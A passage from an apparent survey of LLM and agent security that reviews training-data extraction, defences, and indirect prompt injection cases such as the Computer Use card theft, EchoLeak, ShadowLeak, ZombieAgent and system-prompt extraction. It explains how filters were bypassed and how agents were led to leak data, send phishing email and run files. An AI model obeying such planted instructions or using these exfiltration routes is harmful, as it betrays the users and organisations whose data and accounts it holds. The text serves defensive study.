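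The existing measures are badly suited to finding such leaks. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so under the standard test it counts only if the model also reproduces the text around it. Nasr and colleagues could confirm only text that was already in their collection of public web pages, so they could not have confirmed an email that ChatGPT revealed from a private dataset. Their count is therefore better evidence about leaks of public text than about leaks of private text.

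Fine-tuning on private data can be much riskier, because the dataset is small and developers often train on it several times. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with five passes through the data. When they prompted Llama 2 7B with the text before each email address, it recovered 35.9% of the addresses they tested.

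Wang and Asokan focused on diffusion language models, which fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training emails, perhaps from a court case. When they asked the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to fill in the redacted parts, it recovered 40.5% of the addresses. Redacting a document before release therefore gives little protection if an attacker can use a model that trained on the original.

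These rates are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own email than to a chat model trained on the web. The researchers chose five passes to make sure the model memorised enough to measure, and an employee's address may occur in many messages.

The book experiments show that model weights can store long texts and that safety training does not remove them. They do not provide a usable extraction rate for a personal detail that appeared once among trillions of tokens. Personal details that appear on hundreds of pages are more comparable to the novel, but an attacker could probably find those with a search engine.

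### Defences and their limits

Developers can deduplicate training data by removing repeated passages. Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Near-copies are harder to remove. When Liu and colleagues searched two large web datasets for the longest runs of text they had extracted, exact matching missed about 90% of those over 150 words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation reduced the share missed to about 13%. A deduplication program that compared exact text would have treated many of these copies as different passages. It also wouldn't remove a phone number that appears on many otherwise different pages.

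Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ by a single record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a given record was in the training data, and smaller values of its parameters ε and δ make that limit stricter. Developers usually implement it by capping each example's effect on each weight update and adding random noise to the update.

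Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a certain phone number from a model trained without it. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, adding one record that contains the number raises this chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ten records contain it, the limit rises to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the original chance, or roughly 2%. Differential privacy therefore works best on data that developers have already deduplicated. The noise also makes models less accurate, and choosing a large ε to avoid this weakens the guarantee. Applying either method to a finished model requires retraining it.

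Refusals are easier to implement, but they leave the memorised text in the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested four models, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, continued copyrighted books without a jailbreak, although Grok 3 refused partway through *1984*. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request but complied when the researchers sent it again later. Attackers can also use fine-tuning services to get round refusals, and Nasr and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix without major changes to those services.

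Output filters block replies that match protected text. Google has one for Gemini, and it stopped some extraction attempts in both book studies. Ahmed and colleagues got past it by changing the model's settings and the wording of their requests. With Claude, asking for shorter pieces was enough to avoid refusals. Filters that look for exact matches also miss slightly altered text, such as a passage in a different style.

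Personal data is also hard to filter because the filter's designers must specify what to block. A list of every private detail in the training data would be a target for attackers, while a rule against all phone numbers would stop the model from giving out a restaurant's number. However, a filter can check any reply, including one that leaks text from a prompt, a document store or memory.

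## What an agent pipeline adds to the threat

An agent runs on the same kind of model as a chat assistant, so jailbreaks can still work on it and the model's weights still hold memorised text. The rest of the pipeline adds more weaknesses. In *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divided the threats to agents into those inherited from the model and those specific to agents. They pointed out that an agent's replies affect its later decisions, so an early mistake can carry forward. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that the threats to agents differ in kind from those to a model alone.

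Six changes account for most of the added risk. Outsiders can attack an agent, they have more channels for doing so, and the agent already has access to private data. Its outputs become actions taken with the user's authority. Planted text can stay in the system after a session ends, and the same output may be harmless or harmful depending on where the agent sends it.

### A worked case: attacks on Computer Use

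In February 2025, Li and colleagues demonstrated several of these changes at once by attacking Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer for its user. They also proposed a taxonomy of attacks on agents. The table shows how it applies to their theft of card details.

| Question | Options in the taxonomy | Card theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A malicious user or an external attacker | External attacker |
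| What is the aim? | To extract private data, or to harm the user's system or other people | Private data |
| Where does the attack enter? | Through the agent's surroundings (such as web pages), its memory and databases, or its tools | Google, Reddit and a website |
| What can the attacker see? | The agent's outputs, its design, or neither | Neither |
| How does the attacker write the text? | By hand or with an automated search | By hand |

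For the card theft, the researchers made up a fictional refrigerator, built a realistic product website with a card form, and posted about the product on Reddit. The attack had four steps.

1. The user requests an ordinary errand, and the agent looks for information on a trusted site.
2. The agent opens the attacker's post.
3. Instructions in the post send the agent to the attacker's website.
4. Instructions on that website tell the agent to carry out the harmful action.

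Moderators are less likely to remove the post if the harmful instructions aren't on Reddit. The researchers chose an obscure product to avoid flooding pages that real shoppers use, and they didn't save anything the agent typed into the form.

Two other attacks followed the same route. In one, the agent had to download and run a file from a website that the team had designed to look suspicious. In the other, it had to send phishing emails, which trick recipients into giving away money or information. The emails went out from the user's account and asked a parent for money or card details.

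| Test on Computer Use | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Disclosing card details after reading the Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| Disclosing card details when given the link to the same website directly | 0 of 10 |
| Downloading and running the suspicious file | 10 of 10 |
| Sending the phishing email | 10 of 10 |

The simplest posts worked best. They had no images and gave the agent little reason to visit the website.

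Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 10 of 10 and 0 of 10 to the trust that agents place in established platforms. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the two conditions differed in more than the platform. The Reddit post contained a jailbreak prompt as well as the link, while in the other condition the agent received only the link. The prompt, rather than Reddit's reputation, may therefore explain most of the gap. Putting the same post on an unknown forum would have separated the two explanations.

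The other limits mostly concern how far the results extend. With ten successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 69%. The rates cover only what happens after the agent opens the attacker's post. The researchers checked that the whole attack route worked, but did not measure how often an ordinary user's agent would come across such a post. Computer Use was an early product, and MultiOn, the other web agent in the study, went offline before the team could record its success rates.

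The most important limit of the experiments is that the researchers put the private data, both the card details and the email login, in the system prompt, because Computer Use did not let users log in beforehand. The experiments therefore show that the agent would hand over secrets already in its input, but not that an attacker could get a card number from a separate, protected store. Email, however, could be easier to attack through a more convenient product such as MultiOn's browser extension, which worked inside the user's logged-in account and needed no password.

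To test retrieval, Li and colleagues added one malicious document to a database of more than 10,000 laboratory procedures and labelled its procedure the best for a certain task. PaperQA, a research agent, retrieved that document for all 100 queries that asked for the best procedure, although the database held legitimate alternatives. The result shows how little effort an attacker needs to get text in front of a model. But the queries used the claim that the attacker had written into the document, so differently worded queries might have retrieved it less often.

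### Outsiders and their ways in

Li and colleagues' attacker never contacted the victim, and the same post could have worked against any user whose agent opened it. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of outside attacker. One controls content the agent may read, another tampers with software it depends on, and a third takes over a service it already uses, such as an email account. The survey also lists the entry points, what an attacker needs for each, and where the damage remains.

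| Entry point | What the attacker typically needs | Where the compromise remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and web content | A way to send input or publish text | The current session |
| Document index | A way to change the collection | The index |
| Tools | A tool with weak checks on its inputs | The agent's workspace |
| Online services | An access token with too many permissions | The token |
| Memory | Memory that the attacker can get text into | The memory |
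| Other agents | Messages between agents with weak authentication | The group of agents |
| Plugins and other dependencies | The operator's trust in the supplier | The update channel |

The last two rows go beyond Li and colleagues' taxonomy. The later survey also adds aims that have little to do with private data or harmful actions, such as running up the operator's bill with endless requests.

Some of these openings are ordinary software bugs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code on the host machine. The number of tools is also growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models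 to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only reading data.

Attacks on agents succeed more often through some entry points than others. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks through skill files, which add instructions for particular tasks to an agent, succeeded 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. Web pages had the lowest success rate, though they are the easiest of the three for a stranger to write.

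### Private data and planted text that lasts

An attacker can get a phone number out of a chat model's training data only if the model memorised it and the attacker finds a prompt that makes the model output it. An agent may already have the number in its input, or be able to fetch it with one tool call. The attacker also gets an exact copy, since the agent needs the correct digits to do its job.

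An attack on an agent can also take effect long after the attacker plants the text. Chu sorts attacks into four classes by the delay between planting and harm:

- The harm occurs during the same run of the model, as with most jailbreaks.
- The text stays in the input and takes effect later in the same session.
- The agent saves the text to memory and acts on it in a later session.
- Sessions set no limit on the delay, either because the attacker tampered with the model's weights or because its behaviour drifts gradually without any single attack.

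The third class is hard to detect because saving the planted text looks like an ordinary memory write, using it looks like an ordinary memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both. A chat model without memory does not face this threat, since planted text disappears when the conversation ends.

Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests either of the two slowest classes. Research on slow attacks was especially thin for groups of agents, software suppliers and oversight, which accounted for only 9 of the survey's 144 classifications. One person did all the classifying, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gap is large.

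An agent can lose its safety instructions during a long session, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and some agents drop the oldest part to make room. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe attackers who keep up a harmless conversation until the safety rules are gone, then make the harmful request. They recommend keeping those rules from being dropped and requiring the agent to check what it reads from every memory store.

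### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote the records.

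The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It held some authority from the user and some from the company, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy stressed that the code was correct at first and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler permission to write to its directory. An operator can cause the same problem by connecting a new tool to an agent. An agent that follows suggestions on web pages may be harmless while it can only summarise, but dangerous once it can spend money.

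Hardy's solution was a capability, a kind of token that both identifies a file and authorises a program to write to it. The user would have passed the compiler a token for the debugging file, and the compiler would have used only that token to write the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it by typing its name.

Computer Use was a confused deputy when it sent the phishing emails, because it had permission to send email but the user had not asked for those messages. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the problem for agents the same way, as authorised access put to an unintended use. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that tools turn a small deviation from instructions into a high-impact action, such as a transaction.

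A traditional confused deputy, such as the compiler, is confused about whom it is serving, whereas an agent is confused about what its user intended, according to *Silent Egress* (2026). A user who asks an agent to read a page has authorised the visit, but the agent cannot reliably tell the user's request apart from instructions on the page.

Surapani and colleagues therefore want a check at every tool call. A valid password or token would not be enough. The system would also have to establish whether the right person had authorised that specific action, and whether the text that prompted it came from a source entitled to request it. They use an email inbox to show why both checks matter. The agent needs the user's permission to read the inbox, but strangers write much of its contents.

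*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own permissions to do something its user is not allowed to do. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up. This is closer to the Tymshare incident, where the person giving the instruction lacked permission.

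The two definitions require different defences. Limiting the agent to the permissions of the user making the request would protect the salaries, but it would not have stopped the attacks on Computer Use, because users are allowed to enter their own card numbers and send email from their own accounts.

### When the destination decides the harm

A reader can usually recognise harmful text from a chat model by reading it, perhaps together with the question, but an agent's output may be dangerous only because of what the agent is connected to. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

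This is also why a filter that reads only the output cannot distinguish a purchase from a theft, as Li and colleagues pointed out. Developers could also give the filter the web page, but that would expose it to whatever the attacker wrote there.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an action's safety depends on whether the agent stays within the authority it was granted, and that the model cannot determine this from its inputs. Training therefore cannot make an agent's actions safe, and developers have to enforce the limits when the agent acts.

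The case for enforcement is strong, particularly where nobody has told the model what the user may do. The claim about the inputs is too broad, because the inputs often include the user's request and the website's address. Computer Use disclosed no card details in the ten trials where it received the link directly, so a suspicious destination may sometimes be enough to stop a model. Li and colleagues are more moderate, calling for both access controls and models that judge context better.

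### Three objections

Li and colleagues respond to three objections to their argument. The first is that jailbreaks of standalone models matter more in the long run, because a future model might help someone develop a weapon that endangers millions of people, while a stolen card number is minor by comparison. They reply that attacks on agents are already realistic, could seriously damage security and privacy as agents spread, and might share solutions with jailbreaks.

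This reply gives a good reason to work on agents now, but it does not answer the point about severity, since a small chance of mass deaths could outweigh a large number of thefts. The hope for common solutions is also hard to reconcile with their own argument about filters. Training a classifier to recognise weapons instructions would not teach it to block a card number or a polite email to a parent.

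The second objection is that the flaws belong to the model and would exist without an agent. Li and colleagues answer that databases and memory make privacy attacks easier and that an agent's actions extend the harm. They add that these components also allow defences, such as access controls, that a standalone model cannot have.

The best evidence comes from *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), in which Chiang, Lee and colleagues turned GPT-4o from a chat model into a web agent one part at a time. They gave it ten harmful requests, three times each.

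| Set-up | Runs with no refusal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a chat model | 0 of 30 |
| With the user's request also in the system prompt | 2 of 30 |
| With actions chosen one step at a time | 8 of 30 |
| With web pages and a record of past actions (the full agent) | 14 of 30 |

The full agent completed the harmful task in 10 of the 30 runs on mock websites. On real websites it refused outright in only 3 runs but completed the task in one, apparently because real pages were harder to operate. The study tested malicious users, not outsiders, and ten requests are too few for precise rates. The parts may also interact, so the increase at each step may depend on the order the researchers added them in. Still, the same model went from refusing everything to refusing about half the time, which is hard to explain if the flaws lie only in the model.

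The choice of model still matters. In *ClawSafety*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one agent framework and 48.6% in another, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next safest model, succeeded 55.0% of the time, 15 points above Sonnet's lower rate. A pipeline can also make a model safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster in which an automated search for multi-agent arrangements improved safety by 79.4%. Agents do inherit a weakness from the model, but the pipeline affects both how often attacks exploit it and how much damage they do.

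The third objection is that people also fall for scams and still benefit from the internet. Li and colleagues reply that most people would easily recognise the attacks that fooled the agents, and that attackers can automate such attacks on a large scale. But they didn't test any people. The nearest comparisons come from studies of dark patterns, website designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as signing up for a subscription.

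Two studies differ on whether agents are more susceptible to dark patterns than people are. *DECEPTICON* (2025) reports that dark patterns worked on people in 31.0% of tasks on generated websites and 33.4% on real ones, compared with over 70% for agents. Larger models and models that reasoned more were more susceptible. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns, and five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The studies used different websites, designs and agents, any of which could explain the conflict.

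Neither study tested instructions written for agents, like those in the Reddit posts. A person can see that such instructions are not meant for them, which gives some support to Li and colleagues' claim that people would recognise the attacks. Their point about scale is stronger, and it holds even if agents are no easier to fool than people on average. Different people are fooled by different things, but thousands of users may run the same agent on the same model, so text that works on one copy will probably work on many of the others.

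## Instructions hidden in the content an agent reads

The Reddit post that led Computer Use to give away card details was an indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of this attack, when companies had just begun to connect chat models to search engines and email. Until then, most people had assumed the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that having a model process outside documents is much like running a stranger's code.

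An attacker can put instructions on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve them. The attacker can also email them to the victim or trick the victim into pasting them into a chat. The text can be invisible on the page or hidden in an image. It can also be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

The researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, and applications they had built themselves with simulated email, search and memory. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, so they put instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display. In one test, they instructed Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but specified no tactics. A researcher posed as a journalist, and Bing Chat asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged them to follow a link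 containing a code based on that name. In the simulated email application, the model forwarded the planted text to people in the user's address book.

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed jailbreaks it read on web pages. Its developers had evidently filtered user messages more strictly than web content.

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but they did not show how often it would work. The team reported no success rates, and the simulated applications delivered the planted text to the model automatically. Similar attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective in larger programs.

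### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Role tags label the parts of a model's input, but nothing in the architecture enforces those labels. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, and developers know how to prevent it.

SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's text, such as a name, straight into a database command. A quotation mark in the text can end the name early, so that the database treats the rest as commands. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a blank where the name belongs. The database parses the command separately from the name, so whatever the visitor types can only fill the blank.

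In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The recruiter can mark where the CV begins and ends, but the words between the marks still influence the model's predictions.

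David C, one of the centre's technical directors, therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a reference to the confused deputy problem in computer security. He advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain use of any tool the model can call, and to avoid using a model where that risk would be intolerable. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

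The argument rules out a guarantee that the model itself will ignore planted instructions, but it does not establish how often a model will follow them. Training may still teach a model to ignore most of them. Ordinary software around the model can also block a payment regardless of what the model outputs.

### From planted text to stolen data

A theft by indirect prompt injection has five links, and the attack fails if any one of them breaks.

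1. **The attacker places the text.** A document store that accepts files only from trusted staff keeps most outsiders out. An inbox has to accept messages from strangers.
2. **The agent finds it.** The text must reach the model's input, often in competition with thousands of other documents. The chain breaks if legitimate documents rank higher or a filter removes the planted one.
3. **The model obeys it.** The chain breaks if the model treats the text as information, or recognises the request as harmful and refuses.
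4. **A tool acts.** The agent loop carries out the call that the model outputs, such as a search of the user's inbox for passwords. The chain breaks if the agent has no such tool, lacks permission or must ask the user first.
5. **The data leaves.** The agent might send an email or open a web address that contains the data. The chain breaks if software restricts where the agent can send anything.

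If p₁ is the chance that the first link holds, and each later p is the chance that its link holds once the earlier ones have, the attack succeeds with probability

p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅.

A filter that catches 90% of planted emails cuts this product to a tenth of its value, but the attacker can compensate by sending more emails. Removing every way for data to leave the system makes p₅ zero, so the product is zero however many emails the attacker sends.

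*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent's manipulated decision changes a file or a saved memory, the agent reads the result, and that result influences its next decision.

### Getting planted text retrieved

Many experiments don't test whether an agent would retrieve the planted text in normal use. For example, the researcher makes the planted message the latest email and has the user ask for the latest email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary questions would retrieve planted text.

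They studied retrieval systems that use embeddings to match texts by meaning. The system computes an embedding E(q) for the user's question q and compares it with the embedding of every stored document. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The system passes the most similar documents, five in these tests, to the model.

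Researchers used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one document containing an attacker's instructions. These documents never ranked in the top five results, because the instructions had little to do with the questions.

They then put a short string of tokens x in front of the instructions a and searched for the x that maximised sim(E(q), E(x + a)). Unlike GCG, this search needs no gradients. Their program draws 5,000 random strings, keeps the best-scoring fifth and makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next draw. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models.

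With ten tokens or fewer, the planted document reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. In two harder ones, it typically took about 15 tokens to exceed 80%, so the paper's claim of near-100% retrieval across all 11 is somewhat overstated. The attack's success depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. An attacker therefore has an easier time with questions that a company's files answer badly.

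The attacker still has to guess what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. Strings optimised on a small open model from the Qwen family got the document into the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embeddings. Strings optimised on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that also match keywords or have a second model re-rank the results, either of which might stop the attack.

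They also ran the whole chain on agents built with GPT-4o, using a real employee's mailbox from the Enron collection and ten questions about common work topics, each with one planted email. In one task, the instructions were meant to make the agent send an email containing a phishing link. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, assuming the agent sent the link only when it had retrieved the planted email.

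| What preceded the instructions | Email retrieved | Phishing link sent | Sent when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the user's question | 56% | 38% | 68% |
| An optimised string | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| Both | 100% | 84% | 84% |

The optimised string outperformed the copied question only because it was better at getting the email retrieved. Combining the two also seems to have made the model more likely to follow the hidden instructions, though results varied considerably between runs.

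In the paper's most alarming result, a group of cooperating agents ran code that sent the attacker SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers, in 80% of runs, compared with 2% for a single agent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code received only a request from a trusted agent in the group, without the suspicious email behind it. But they also rewrote the planted instructions for the group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several agents. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may follow the planted instructions less often. The retrieval results do not depend on the model that reads the documents.

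### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An email assistant can meet all three with a single account, because the inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it and the assistant can send replies.

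The third condition is easy to meet by accident. Loading an image from a website sends that site a request, and the requested address can contain stolen text. A link has the same effect if the user clicks it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that sent out the data. These fixes leave the model just as vulnerable to injected instructions, and they don't protect users who connect tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor controls the combination.

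Removing one of the three conditions prevents data exfiltration but may leave other attacks open. An agent without access to private data can still do damage if it reads untrusted content and has a powerful tool, as when Computer Use downloaded and ran a suspicious file.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, met all three conditions in 2025. It answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat history, and anyone could give it text to read by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through such an email, and they called the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes it.

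The attacker sends one email. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email direct the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the web address of an image. When Copilot's reply appears on screen, the employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the information to the attacker. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or click anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

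The researchers did not know how Copilot searched a mailbox, so they could not optimise the text for it as Chang and colleagues later did for known embedding models. Instead, they wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each. Retrieval systems often split long documents into pieces, and each piece gave the email another chance to match a question.

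Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for planted instructions | To keep hostile text away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links from replies | To stop links and images from carrying data out | The filter did not recognise every way of writing a link or image |
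| List of sites allowed to supply images | To stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch content from other sites |
| References to sources | To show the user where an answer came from | The model followed an instruction not to mention the email |

The link filter and the list of sites each checked one part of the route by which data could leave. If the list had worked, the attacker could still have stolen data by getting the employee to click a link. A complete link filter would have stopped both versions of the attack. Ravia regards the central flaw as an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to use data from inside it. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the sender of the email uses the employee's access.

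Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January and withheld the details until Microsoft had fixed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Aim published its findings and the flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw against customers.

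Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has since begun stripping some links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added an option to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. This removes the untrusted content, but Copilot may then miss a relevant email from a customer.

EchoLeak's claim to be first depends on its needing no click from the user. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim would reply that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile document, or greatly limited what the attacker could take. Aim published a working demonstration but no success rate, and it sells protection against this kind of attack. Microsoft's severity rating and repairs are better evidence that the flaw was serious.

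### What the fixes left open

EchoLeak sent the data through the employee's browser, so a company could in principle have watched for the request. In *ShadowLeak* (2025), the security firm Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads websites and, with the user's permission, connected accounts such as Gmail. A planted email made the agent look up an employee's personal details in the inbox and open a web address containing them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user nor the employer could see it. Radware also found no limit on which sites the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT restricted the sites from which it would display images.

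The model refused Radware's first requests to send personal details and treated the attacker's address as suspicious. The researchers succeeded only after they worked out which tool to exploit, made the request look like an authorised office task and disguised the data from later checks. Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version of the attack but does not give the number of trials. It told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* also reported the fix.

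OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware bypassed this restriction with ZombieAgent, which it reported in September 2025. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, and the agent spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order, without having to alter any of them. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware (2026) announced that the attack could also persist in ChatGPT's memory.

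ZombieAgent shows why it is hard to block every route by which an agent can leak data. If private data determines which of 36 addresses an agent opens, each request reveals up to log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits of information. With ten addresses, one for each digit from 0 to 9, an agent can leak a 16-digit card number in 16 requests. A rule against editing addresses therefore does not prevent the leak if the attacker can choose the addresses in advance and see which ones the agent opens.

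Reprompt, an attack that the security firm Varonis disclosed in January 2026, affected the personal version of Microsoft Copilot. The victim clicked a link to the real Copilot website with a prompt already filled in, and the attacker's server then supplied further instructions. This is a version of a trick Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, in which users enter the hostile text themselves. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

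Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken agents in about ten days. One team, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's email and documents. The software did not check that the request came from the user, so the attack did not need hidden text to fool the model.

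## Private data held in prompts, document stores and memory

An agent works with private text outside its training data, such as the operator's instructions, a company's documents, notes about past users and messages from other agents. This text appears word for word in the model's input, which makes it easier to extract than memorised training text. Refusal training is also harder to apply, because an agent has to repeat parts of its input to fill in a form or answer a question about a document, while a chat model can be almost as useful without ever reciting its training data.

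A malicious user can ask for private text that belongs to the operator or to other users, and a third-party attacker can collect it through a tool. An agent may also share too much with a legitimate recipient, even without an attack.

### System prompts

Competitors may want to copy an agent's system prompt, and attackers can search it for exceptions to the agent's rules. If the prompt allows fuller answers in an educational setting, for example, an attacker can claim to be a teacher.

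Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that extracts system prompts by talking to other models. It has 28 strategies, some for single messages and others for whole conversations, and up to 20 attempts per target. Before each attempt it gives every strategy s the score

r + √2 · √(ln N / n),

where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies that the agent has hardly used.

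The team's best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which disclosed 6,973 tokens of its own instructions when asked. The helper agents it delegates work to refused at first to disclose their prompts, but Claude Code got them once the researchers told it to use extraction strategies. One of these prompts scored 0.94 on a measure of similarity in meaning when compared with a copy that others had recovered from the program's files.

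The evidence for the main result, that extraction succeeded on all 41 commercial models tested, is much weaker. The researchers could not see the true prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different strategies produced similar text. A model that invented the same generic rules each time would pass this test. The researchers also used the models through an API (a connection for other programs), where the customer normally writes the system prompt, so some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. About a quarter of the models named the wrong developer, which also suggests that some of the text was invented.

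In a separate test with known prompts, telling the model not to reveal its prompt reduced extraction quality by only 6.0%. Adding a description of the attack types to the prompt reduced it by 18.4%.

Long prompts are harder to steal. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 150 prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of over 4,000. An older attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when they hid the model's reasoning and tool calls. Their own attack fills in a template of a typical agent prompt one part at a time, using each recovered part to support the next request. On six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers, it improved on earlier attacks by an average of 12.2% in similarity to the real prompt and 34.3% in how well the copy reproduced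 the agent's behaviour.

Similarity scores can mislead, because a serious leak may score lower than a useless extraction. In one of the team's examples, the real prompt told an agent to read a calendar and summarise upcoming events. A copy that told the agent to refuse to do so scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of shared wording, while a reworded copy that described the right task scored 27.

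### Documents supplied by retrieval

A company's assistant may answer customers' questions from documents that the customers are not supposed to read. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues studied attacks in which someone with permission to question such a system tries to copy its documents. A typical attack query first mentions a topic, which determines what the system retrieves, and then asks the model to repeat the text it has received.

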